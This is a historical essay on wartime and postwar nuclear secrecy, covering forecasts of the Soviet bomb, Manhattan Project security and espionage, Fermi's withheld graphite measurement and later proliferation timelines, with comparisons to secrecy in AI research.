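J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". In 1954 he admitted that this was a bad guess.

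Groves knew more about the bomb than anyone else, but his forecasts of how long the monopoly would last were among the worst. Gordin finds that people with more secret information tended to predict a longer monopoly and to be less accurate than those with less. He gives several reasons. Physicists such as Szilard thought the secret of the bomb was the physics, and they had met and come to respect the leading Soviet physicists before the war. Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, thought the hard part was the industry, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. He also knew about the uranium monopoly, which was too secret for most other forecasters to take into account. He knew more than most about Soviet spying as well, but he seems to have ignored it.

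The tendency is based on about ten people, and it has exceptions. Bethe, for example, was an insider who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. The physicists' prediction was also better than their reasoning. Gordin points out that the obstacles Groves listed, such as the lack of uranium and the damaged industry, were what slowed the Soviets most. Groves wrongly assumed that a government would not force a starving country to overcome them, whatever the hardship.

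Groves's forecast of September 1945 is better than it looks in the table. He allowed the Soviets three years for the science and, if they made a major effort, five years for the industry. It is unclear whether he meant to add the two. If both ran at the same time, as in the catch-up formula, he was forecasting a Soviet bomb in September 1950, which is closer to the date of the first Soviet test than any other dated forecast made in 1945.

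Part of the trouble was that forecasters seldom said what they were forecasting. In December 1945 Senator Arthur Vandenberg wrote that Russia could "work out this atom science" in perhaps two years. That may have been about right for the science, but it was not a prediction of a bomb. Other forecasters could have meant a working reactor, a test or a stockpile. People also got into the habit of saying "five years." They said it in 1945 and were still saying it in 1948, so the predicted date kept moving later. Because everyone seemed to agree on the number, few people noticed how different their reasons were.

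The CIA had the most time to correct itself, but its forecasts got worse. In 1946 it expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In a July 1948 memorandum to President Truman, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, it called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 most probable. It repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Burr found that it did so again on 20 September, three weeks after the test, while other officials were studying radioactive dust that an Air Force weather plane had collected between Japan and Alaska. Truman announced the Soviet explosion three days later.

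Steury blames the analysts' faith in their estimates of Soviet uranium, which they had taken from pre-war geological surveys. In January 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. American factories made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity is used to extract uranium metal from ore, and there was no other plausible use for such a large amount, which was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts set the evidence aside because they believed the Soviets did not have enough ore for a programme of that size.

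The analysts' estimate was wrong mainly because they did not know when the first Soviet reactor had started up. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor, like the American one of December 1942, and would move no faster from there than the Americans had. That made January 1950 the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. But the Soviet reactor, F-1, had started up more than five months before the estimate, and Stalin had ordered it kept secret from other countries. With the correct start date, the same calculation would have given early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual test.

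By July 1949 American intelligence was closer to the truth, but its evidence pointed to the wrong kind of reactor. The State Department explained in a covering note that analysts had proof of a large Soviet programme for heavy water, a possible moderator for reactors that run on natural uranium. They had not heard even a rumour of the Soviets making graphite pure enough to serve as a moderator, though they did not rule it out. The reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb used graphite and had been running, with interruptions, for a year. The analysts also thought the Saxon mines would be empty in about a year, but on Shamberg's figures, deliveries from Eastern Europe rose by two-thirds in 1950.

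### What the monopoly gained

The Soviet Union ended the American atomic monopoly in four years, so the monopoly was not in itself a decisive lead. The United States could still have used it during those years to win something permanent, such as a Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe or an agreement to put atomic energy under international control, but it won neither.

James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, thought the bomb would put pressure on the Soviets in negotiations. Stalin expected this and decided to give way less often. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Soviet policy after Hiroshima aimed to build a bomb quickly and, in the meantime, to deny the Americans any diplomatic benefit from theirs. In 1946 Stalin told a British newspaper correspondent that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves, and he accused his own foreign minister of being too soft on the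 West. The two governments did not discuss the substance of international control between Hiroshima and June 1946, when talks on it opened at the United Nations. In June 1948, while the United States still had its monopoly, Stalin cut off the land routes to West Berlin.

Stalin could be stubborn because he did not expect the Americans to attack. They were demobilising and tired of war, and they had few bombs. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists two in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, from six in 1945 to 235 in 1949, but on either count the United States had at most a few dozen bombs until 1948. The exact numbers were secret, but Stalin had a fair idea of them. According to the memoirs of the man he chose to run the Soviet uranium mines, Stalin said that the Americans had only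 a few bombs and would need about five years to arm their air force properly. He wanted his own bomb by then.

The monopoly probably made Stalin more careful. He blockaded Berlin but avoided a war over it, and many American officials came to believe that the bomb had helped. Korea is stronger evidence. Burr writes that having his own bomb emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean plan to invade the South, which suggests that not having one had held him back. But the communist victory in China's civil war in 1949 would have encouraged him anyway. And since he did not want a major war for another 20 or 30 years, he might have avoided one in the 1940s even if the Americans had had no bomb.

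A longer monopoly would have been more valuable per year, because the stockpile was growing so fast. If the Soviet test had come in 1951, as Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected, the United States would have had 438 bombs by then, according to the Department of Energy's count, and Stalin would have had to decide about Korea without a bomb of his own. The economist Raymond Franck writes in his foreword to Shamberg's study that the American policy of containing the Soviet Union assumed a nuclear monopoly for most of the 15 or so years that containment might take. After that assumption failed, Truman's advisers used the policy paper NSC 68, of April 1950, to call for a huge increase in military spending.

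## What did wartime secrecy hide, and what did the spies carry out?

When President Roosevelt approved the Army's bomb project in March 1942, he demanded "absolute secrecy". Officials came to read this as an order to hide even the existence of the Manhattan Project, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data*.

The project's leaders feared that secrets would leak from universities, so they moved weapon design to Los Alamos, an isolated site in New Mexico where censors read the mail. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, every worker on the project, including construction crews, signed a pledge of silence. General Groves insisted on compartmentalisation. The physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself. Most scientists at Los Alamos wanted to exchange ideas freely. In June 1943, Oppenheimer wrote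 rules for the laboratory that fell between their wishes and Groves's.

Hiring people was another way to keep them quiet. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton because he had signed political petitions. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, overruled the Navy. The press had already speculated about fission, and Bush thought a physicist under suspicion would spread less information inside the project, under oath and observation.

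Project leaders also kept the secret from Congress, which could stop the work by cutting off the money. Germany probably had no way to stop it. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to attack the project's budget in public unless someone told him what the money was for. The Secretary of War refused, and Engel eventually gave way.

Press censorship was voluntary. The government circulated lists of topics to avoid but could only rebuke an editor who ignored them. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) is about a March 1944 article in the Cleveland Press. The reporter had heard about a guarded city called Los Alamos while on holiday in New Mexico. He named Oppenheimer as its director and repeated local rumours of huge explosions and a ray that stopped aircraft engines. Groves blocked any follow-up and considered having the reporter drafted and sent to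 the Pacific, until he learned that the man was in his sixties.

The Federation of American Scientists article *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) quotes totals from the project's official history. Security agents handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless. The total is large partly because agents tried to trace every leak to its source, but they still missed the most important ones.

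### Germany and Japan

Against Germany and Japan, the secrecy worked. Both countries heard rumours, but neither got a spy into the project.

The best-known evidence about Germany comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German nuclear scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded them. When the group heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, suggested that some amateur had bluffed the Americans. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, treats the recordings with caution because some of the scientists may have suspected they were being recorded and others hardly spoke.

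He finds stronger evidence in questions that German intelligence sent to one of its agents in the United States, whose radio the FBI secretly controlled. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover described them in a February 1945 memo. The Germans asked where the Americans made heavy water, which laboratories handled large amounts of uranium and how they shielded their workers, but did not ask about enriching uranium. By then the Americans were running huge reactors at Hanford that used graphite instead of heavy water, so whoever wrote the questions knew almost nothing about the project.

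Scraps of information did reach Germany. A source in Switzerland told Heisenberg about a new American heavy-water plant, and in 1944 an official asked him about a rumour that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. But the Allies had thoroughly compromised German intelligence, and the German physicists were so sure they were ahead that they seem never to have checked. Wellerstein concludes that American secrecy was good enough only with some luck. A more attentive enemy could have worked out what the Americans were doing, as the Soviet Union did.

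### What reached Moscow

The Soviet Union had advantages that Germany lacked. It was an ally, and thousands of Americans belonged to the Communist Party, many of them well educated. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)* describes most of the atomic spies as volunteers who acted out of conviction and did not know about each other. The main known sources were these:

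| Source | Position | When | What he passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | Autumn 1941 | The British MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British programme, then at Los Alamos from August 1944 | From late 1941 | British research, then the properties of plutonium and a detailed design of the implosion bomb |
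| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | From October or November 1944 | A description of the implosion bomb |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | By September 1945 | Details of the explosive lenses (the shaped charges) and the initiator |
| George Koval | Army radiation-safety officer at Oak Ridge and then Dayton, Ohio | 1944–45 | Information on polonium production and probably on the initiator |
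| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Los Alamos from December 1944 | Unknown | Unknown |

The initiator is a small device at the centre of the bomb that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction, and the American one used polonium.

Cairncross delivered the MAUD findings at about the time American scientists received them, but Kurchatov did not see them for another year. He judged that very good physicists had written the report and that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. In the spring of 1943 he learned from other stolen papers that a natural-uranium reactor would produce plutonium, and that plutonium could fuel a bomb. Nobody is certain who supplied those papers. Ord suggests Fuchs, but also lists a physicist codenamed "Perseus", who supposedly passed 237 summaries of secret research that spring. Klehr and Haynes (2019) write in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* that "there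 was no Perseus". By their account, Russian intelligence invented him in the 1990s to protect Hall, who was still alive.

Fuchs did the most damage. He told Soviet physicists that some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which makes the simple gun design useless for a plutonium bomb. They could not have known this themselves because they had no plutonium to test. He also described the components and dimensions of the bomb that the Americans tested at Trinity, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of it.

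Compartmentalisation did little to limit what Fuchs could steal, because he needed the secrets for his work. He was a senior theorist who helped develop implosion. Carr (2020), the laboratory's historian, writes in *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy* that Fuchs knew as much about the implosion bomb as anyone. Seborer worked on the circuits that fired the detonators and saw only part of the project. The lawyer who ran him claimed that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But a 1947 Soviet intelligence message described his group as hardly used, and Carr doubts that Seborer knew enough to matter much.

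Security agents found Soviet contacts among scientists at Berkeley and Chicago, and had them dismissed or drafted into the Army. At Los Alamos, however, Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that phone-tapping and mail-reading did not catch a single spy. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, which led the FBI to Greenglass. The FBI identified Hall from decoded Soviet cables but never charged him, because a trial would have revealed the codebreaking. It learned about Seborer from an informant in 1955, four years after he had left the country. The public first heard of Koval's spying in 2007, when Vladimir Putin honoured him after his death, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*.

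Project officials did not know how badly they had failed. Judging by the spies they had found, they claimed in a page of the official history written in 1944 that prompt action in each espionage case had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, reports that the government released this page only in September 2014, having accidentally left it out when it finished declassifying the history that July.

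Very few people had to betray the project. Ord cites an estimate that implies 2,000 to 5,000 scientists at Los Alamos, so the four known spies there were at most one in 500, or a smaller share if soldiers and technicians are counted. The Department of Energy's historians think it highly unlikely that anyone could have prevented the spying, given how many Americans sympathised with communism. Ord admits that this sympathy makes the case unusual, but he still expects spying to work well against new technologies. He guesses that even an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos had would lose its key ideas between two months and two years after each breakthrough.

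### How much time did the spies save?

Most estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviets fall between one and two years. The Department of Energy's historians say at least 12 to 18 months. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, says two years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's history of the Soviet programme, reports that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. That is between 16 months and a little over three years after their actual first test.

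Rhodes bases his estimate that spying saved the Soviets two years mainly on plutonium. They learned about it from spies in March 1943, 29 months before the Americans revealed it in August 1945. His estimate assumes that the Soviets would not have thought of plutonium themselves in that time. But physicists in the United States, Germany and Britain had each worked out the idea between May 1940 and early 1941, and an American paper on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, had been in print since 1940. Kurchatov also had a tiny staff and hardly any uranium, so he could not do much with the idea before the war ended. The early news therefore probably saved less than two years.

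The bomb design is easier to assess. On Shamberg's dates, the Soviets solved the last design problems at most seven months before the plutonium was ready. If they had needed an extra 18 months to invent implosion themselves, the plutonium would have been ready before the design, and the test would have come about 11 months later than it did. The delay also has a rough upper limit, because the Soviets began to produce highly enriched uranium in 1951. Even if they had never mastered implosion, they could have tested a uranium bomb with the simple gun design soon afterwards, unless their enrichment plants would also have taken longer without stolen information.

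Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure how much time espionage saved, because the Soviets did not fully trust the stolen material and repeated all the work. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his information came from, so when he suggested promising lines of research at meetings, they admired his intuition. Repeating work is still faster than doing it first, because scientists can skip the dead ends, and Kurchatov wrote that espionage let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases". Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, "though I think more slowly". All of this is consistent with espionage saving the Soviets about a year, perhaps two. If so, secrecy that kept out every spy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six.

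### Leaks that no guard could stop

In early 1942 Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the armed forces, looked through foreign journals to see who had cited his discovery that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. Nobody had, and the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing altogether. Flerov concluded that they were working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to warn Stalin.

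The gap in published research was easy to notice. A wartime item in TIME reported that American scientific journals had agreed to censor themselves, that atom-smashing research at the University of California was now secret, and that the Physical Review was so short of material that it came out half as often. Yet this clue did not help Germany. At Farm Hall, Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, remarked on the missing papers, but by then the war in Europe was over.

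Publishing did not always spread knowledge, either. The Soviets overlooked the neptunium paper for three years, until they learned from stolen documents why it mattered. By then, they had already noticed that other papers were missing. The Americans might have hidden the gap by continuing to print harmless papers under the same famous scientists' names, but Ord is not sure there was any realistic way to avoid the problem.

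People could also work out the secret from what they already knew. Seven Indian scientists who toured the United States in early 1945 alarmed the project's security officers by asking to see the enrichment plant in Tennessee. They said they had deduced what it was for, and that any technical person could.

The biggest leak was the bombing of Hiroshima, which proved that an atomic bomb could work. This proof was especially valuable to the Soviet Union because Stalin's government had not trusted its own spies. According to a Soviet intelligence officer quoted in Carnegie Quarterly, Beria suspected that their reports were meant to lure the country into spending a fortune on work that had no future. The destruction of a city could not be a trick, and it set off Stalin's crash programme. The news also helped the German scientists at Farm Hall. Once they accepted that the bomb was real, they fairly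 quickly worked out how it probably functioned, although they were still confused about some of it. The United States could have withheld this proof only by not using the bomb.

### The Smyth Report

Six days after Hiroshima, the US government published a book about how it had made the bomb. The physicist Henry Smyth had written it for Groves. It described how the project separated isotopes, built reactors and made plutonium, but left out implosion.

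Groves wanted the book because thousands of scientists were about to go home and talk. By publishing some facts, he could make clear that the rest were still secret and prosecute anyone who revealed them. The scientists wanted it because they believed citizens of a democracy needed to understand the weapon. British officials resisted publication, and Truman settled the matter only after the bombing of Nagasaki. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog notes that some critics at the time thought Groves was protecting the wrong things. He guarded the details but released the general outline, including which methods had worked, and that outline might be enough to lead others to the details.

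Ord thinks the report would have helped most other countries greatly but gave the Soviets little information that their spies had not already supplied. It confirmed some unreliable reports, and it probably also had an advantage over stolen documents because Kurchatov could let anyone read it. The Soviets translated it and printed it so widely that the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn came across a copy in a labour camp and lectured on it to his fellow prisoners.

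The best-known slip in the report concerns reactor poisoning. Some atoms produced by fission absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction, a problem that had nearly shut down the reactors at Hanford. One sentence in the first edition, of about 1,000 copies, mentioned the problem, but it was deleted from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian translation and found that it mostly followed the Princeton edition but included the deleted sentence word for word. The Soviets had compared the two editions, and the deletion showed them what the Americans thought worth hiding.

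The deletion probably did less harm than the original mistake, since the first edition already stated the problem plainly. The censors also did not remove the sentence from every edition. A reader of the blog compared several copies and found it in the 1945 British edition and a 1947 American government reprint.

### What secrecy was for

After the war, many scientists argued that the only real secret had been whether a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. The rest, they said, was natural facts that physicists in any country could discover. Wellerstein points out that this argument assumes secrecy was meant to keep the monopoly forever.

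Groves and the better-informed generals had the more modest aim of slowing other countries down and raising their costs. They knew that other countries could learn the physics, but a bomb programme also depended on countless industrial tricks that would take time and money to reinvent. The expense might deter some governments, and delaying the rest by a few years was worthwhile even if they eventually got the bomb.

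The scientists and Groves were each right about part of the problem. The independent discoveries of the chain reaction and the idea of a plutonium bomb support the scientists, and the Soviets' years of trouble with their reactors and plutonium plants support Groves. But most of that trouble came from building the plants, which would have been hard even with every American blueprint. Secrecy delayed the Soviets only by making them work out for themselves what the Americans already knew, and the spies spared them much of that work.

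Groves's view also allowed for publishing some research and guarding other research. In November 1945, at his request, a committee that included Oppenheimer, Compton and Ernest Lawrence drew up rules for deciding which wartime research to release. Wartime security had treated information as either secret or safe, but the committee recognised degrees of danger. Its report became the basis for later American policy on declassifying nuclear research.

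## Did withholding a graphite measurement stop the German bomb?

The best-known claim that nuclear secrecy changed the war concerns a measurement Enrico Fermi made in New York in 1940, two years before the Army took over the American bomb project. Fermi found that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a promising material for a nuclear reactor. Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish the result, and he withheld it. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made a similar measurement, got a much higher value, and had no American figure to check it against. Germany gave up on graphite, relied on scarce heavy water, and never got a reactor to work.

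Aschenbrenner tells this story in *Situational Awareness*, near the end of his argument for guarding AI research. He writes that the missing check sent Germany down "a decisive wrong path that ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort". Historians had made similar claims. Weart wrote in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Reed judged in *Walther Bothe's Graphite* (2020) that abandoning graphite set the German programme back "irreparably".

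### Szilard's campaign

Szilard had wanted physicists to keep chain reactions secret since 1935, when he proposed sharing results only among nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists were unenthusiastic. Early in 1939 Szilard sent a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to ask Fermi to keep quiet about fission. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, by which he meant ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", according to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*.

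That March, physicists at Columbia University and in Paris found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to hold back its papers, and Szilard's friends persuaded a laboratory in Washington and two leading British physicists to join a pact of secrecy. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the Paris group, refused. He had heard of the pact only from two refugees, and a mistaken press report had convinced him that the Americans were already publishing. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed his team's estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, enough for a chain reaction. According to Weart, this paper prompted the first official research programmes in Britain and Germany. The Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German War Office two days after it appeared.

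Szilard had more success withholding results in 1940. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite. Weart writes that Szilard asked the journal to delay printing it. According to Szilard's own draft memoir, *America 1938 through November 1940*, he also used the paper to put pressure on the government, which had been ignoring him. He had Albert Einstein warn officials that it would appear if they were not interested, and they then asked Szilard to wait.

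The graphite measurement came next. Aschenbrenner dates it to the autumn, but *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* places it in the spring. When Szilard suggested withholding the result, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, eventually sided with Szilard and asked Fermi to keep the result secret. By the summer, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had persuaded journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. The government took no part in Pegram's request or Breit's arrangement with the journals.

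### What a moderator does

Neutrons leave a splitting uranium nucleus at about 20 million metres per second. Uranium-238, which makes up more than 99% of natural uranium, tends to slow and capture neutrons moving that fast. Neutrons that have slowed to a couple of thousand metres per second mostly bounce off uranium-238 but are very likely to split uranium-235. Reactor designers therefore spread pieces of uranium through a moderator, a material that has to slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many, but heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and very pure graphite both work well.

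Physicists express how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons as a cross-section, the size of the target it presents, measured in barns. Carbon's cross-section is about 0.0032 barns, while boron's is 767 barns, about 240,000 times larger. Seven boron atoms per million carbon atoms therefore more than double graphite's neutron absorption.

Bothe and his colleague Peter Jensen built a sphere 110 centimetres across from graphite made by Siemens, which they described as probably the purest carbon that anyone made in quantity. They put a neutron source in the middle and measured the diffusion length, which is roughly how far slow neutrons spread before the graphite absorbs them. It was 36 centimetres, where Werner Heisenberg's theoretical figures implied 61. They calculated the absorption from the formula

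σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where σₐ is the absorption cross-section, N the number of atoms in a cubic centimetre, σₛ the cross-section for scattering (bouncing neutrons away) and L the diffusion length. The answer was 9.2 millibarns.

To test whether impurities caused the short diffusion length, they burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and measured how strongly the 3.3 grams of ash absorbed neutrons. If they had, the ash should have absorbed about 25% of the neutrons, but it absorbed 7%. They concluded that carbon itself accounted for 7.5 of the 9.2 millibarns of absorption. Another German physicist had calculated that a graphite reactor would fail at 7.8 millibarns, so even perfectly pure graphite looked nearly hopeless.

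### The 2025 re-analysis

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2025) reexamines the wartime reports of both countries and simulates Bothe's experiment with modern data. It finds that Bothe made one important mistake, which Fermi made too. Both used a scattering cross-section of about 4 barns for carbon, while the modern figure is 4.93. Because the cross-section is in the denominator of the formula, they overestimated absorption by about a fifth.

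| Graphite | Wartime value (millibarns) | Corrected value (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, used by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| National Carbon AGS/AGX | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| U.S. Graphite DCC | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Speer | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| National Carbon AGOT, made for Fermi's reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 |

Even after the correction, the German graphite absorbed nearly twice as much as the best American graphite, because it contained more boron. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, reported that Siemens graphite contained two to ten boron atoms per million, and by March 1942 he had narrowed this to six to eight. Park and colleagues simulated carbon with seven boron atoms per million and a trace of cadmium, and got 7.7 millibarns again. The close match is partly luck, because Bothe's margin of error on the diffusion length allows anything from about 6.9 to 8.6 millibarns,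 but even the lowest value is well above every American sample.

The simulation also rules out Heisenberg's 1967 explanation that air between the blocks had spoiled Bothe's experiment. If the sphere had been just 1% air, the absorption would have come out at 17.7 millibarns. Bothe did miss the boron, but a colleague had tested similar graphite and found none, and Bothe assumed that any impurity that survived a graphite furnace at 2,400°C would survive burning at 700°C. In fact, much of the boron escaped with the smoke, by a process that chemists worked out only in the 1950s.

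Fermi had run into the same puzzle about two weeks earlier. The ash of his Speer graphite absorbed less than half as much as its measured boron content implied. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping during burning. A physicist at National Carbon, the rival company that had measured the boron for him, dismissed the idea for much the same reasons as Bothe. EPJ's own summary, *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program*, overstates the effect of these tests in saying that they put both men off graphite. Szilard had doubts, but he kept pressing manufacturers for graphite with less boron.

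The Americans then had some luck with their materials. Manufacturers make graphite by baking coke, a solid left over from heating coal or oil. In the winter of 1941–42, two of the project's physicists visited the Speer company in Pennsylvania, which had found that petroleum coke from the nearby Kendall refinery was unusually pure. In May 1942 a test assembly of Speer's graphite reached a multiplication factor of 0.995, meaning that 1,000 neutrons in one generation led to 995 in the next. A self-sustaining reaction needs at least 1,000. National Carbon then made a still purer grade by raising its furnaces to 3,000°C, and had its workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. Fermi's reactor ran that December. On the corrected figures, the better coke reduced absorption by 1.0 millibarn and the hotter furnaces reduced it by another 0.4. Heat drives out metals but leaves most of the boron, so manufacturers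 had to start with coke that contained little of it.

Siemens imported American petroleum coke until January 1940, but during the war it turned increasingly to coke made from coal. Nobody knows exactly what went into Bothe's blocks, because the firm's main offices ended up under Soviet occupation and few of its records are available. Park and colleagues conclude that German graphite was impractical and that rejecting it was rational.

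### If Fermi had published

Fermi withheld a figure of 3.0 millibarns for pure carbon. This is close to the modern value, but Park and colleagues think he got it through errors that canceled out. When his group repeated the measurement in 1942, it got 4.9. A German reader in 1941 would not have known about the errors. He would have seen a measurement that agreed with Heisenberg's theory and differed from Bothe's by a factor of two and a half, and would probably have suspected Bothe's graphite at once. He might also have concluded that American firms were selling graphite good enough for a reactor.

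German physicists could have pursued that suspicion. In March 1940 the Göttingen physicist Georg Joos had made nearly boron-free carbon from sugar, and he proposed that a chemical company make a few kilograms. Bothe was enthusiastic, and that June he suggested building a test reactor with this kind of carbon. In 1947 a former Siemens manager wrote to Heisenberg that his firm could have supplied purer graphite for research at any time, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg agreed that this was probably true and blamed the authorities' lack of interest. Park and colleagues suspect that the manager was thinking of hotter furnaces, which would not have removed the boron.

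Publishing the number would not have guaranteed that anyone used it. Soviet physicists published their results on graphite as a moderator in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and Ord finds no sign that the countries that needed them noticed. The Germans also corrected much of the mistake themselves. Hanle pointed out in April 1941 that boron might explain Bothe's result. In February 1942 an Army review accepted that the graphite had contained boron and that carbon's true absorption was probably lower than Bothe's figure. It still rejected graphite because it considered purer material "practically impossible" to produce. Not having the American number therefore misled the German Army for thirteen months at most.

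Germany's own secrecy may have prolonged that period. The Army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never saw Hanle's findings directly.

Those thirteen months had some value, because the Army was still paying for the research and had not yet prepared for a long war. But even a physicist who knew exactly what was wrong would have needed hundreds of tons of clean graphite. Sugar could supply only kilograms, and nobody invented the chlorine treatment that removes boron until 1947. Every kind of coke was so scarce that steelmakers could not get enough. Koester (1980) calculated in *Zum unvollendeten ersten deutschen Kernreaktor 1942/1944* that a reactor using Bothe's graphite would have worked. Park and colleagues accept this but reply that the reactor would have been too much larger than Fermi's to be practical.

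Heavy water was also a better choice than the usual story implies. Ord notes that a heavy-water reactor needs only one or two tonnes of uranium, compared with about 50 for graphite. But heavy water was hard to get, since most of it came from a single plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The Germans also wasted years on reactors with uranium in layers. They first tried the more efficient lattice, with separate lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator, in February 1945. That reactor came very close to working, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

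The German effort was small. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) counts about 20 experimental reactors and test assemblies in Germany up to the end of the war and about 60 in the United States. Two groups worked separately, one under Heisenberg and the other under the Army physicist Kurt Diebner. In December 1941, with the German army stuck outside Moscow, the Army told its scientists that it could justify the work only if they were certain of a use for it in the foreseeable future. It then cut the funding and gave up control of the project, when the United States was about to increase funding and put its own project under Army control.

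The timing makes a German bomb even less likely. At the American pace of 31 and a half months from first reactor to first explosion, Germany would have needed a working reactor by late September 1942, about ten weeks before Fermi's, to have a bomb by the time it surrendered in May 1945. It would also have had to build plutonium plants on the American scale while the Allies were bombing it.

### What is left of the case for secrecy

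Withholding the measurement probably did not stop a German bomb. It was still sensible, since Fermi had to give up only one publication and Szilard could not have known how badly the German programme would go. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace, who thinks his secrecy efforts probably slowed the Germans in expectation, but may not have made much difference because the Germans fell so far behind for other reasons.

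Secrecy can leave a mistake uncorrected. Ord reports that Britain also measured graphite wrongly and gave up on it until the Americans pointed out the error, so in this case secrecy left an ally misinformed. But a rival can find its own mistakes, as Hanle did within three months. For AI, the story therefore supports only the claim that hiding a result may delay a rival that has made a mistake and is slow to check, which is weaker than Aschenbrenner's claim. It gives little reason to expect a lead of years.

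Some of Szilard's other secrets may have mattered more. If published, his reactor paper could have led both German and Soviet physicists to better designs. But the Germans would have learned little from a paper on plutonium that he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold in 1940, because they worked out the same idea that July.

Szilard probably lost his best chance to delay the German programme through secrecy in April 1939, when Germany had no official uranium programme and only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were counting the neutrons from fission. If Joliot-Curie had agreed to wait before publishing, the German government might have started later. But Joos wrote to the authorities after hearing a colleague lecture on fission, and German physicists could have made the measurement themselves, so the delay might have been only a few months.

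## What have secrecy and export controls delayed in later nuclear programmes?

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but Knox and Squassoni (2021) counted nine. The basic physics of the bomb had been in print since the 1940s, so ignorance of it cannot explain the low number. To stop the bomb from spreading, governments had also classified designs, restricted exports, promised to defend their allies, and in 1968 agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

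### Eleven programmes

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans lists 17 serious attempts to build a bomb. He measures each from the government's decision to pursue one to the first successful test, the first operational weapon or the end of the attempt. The table uses his dates for 11 of the attempts, with Iran updated to 2025.

| Country | Start | First test or weapon | Years |
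|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1946 | Test, 1952 | 6 |
| France | 1954 | Test, 1960 | 6 |
| China | 1955 | Test, 1964 | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | Untested weapon, about 1973 | 15 |
| India | 1964 | Test, 1974 | 10 |
| Libya | 1970 | None; gave up in 2003 | 33 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Untested weapon, 1990 | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Untested weapon, 1979 | 5 |
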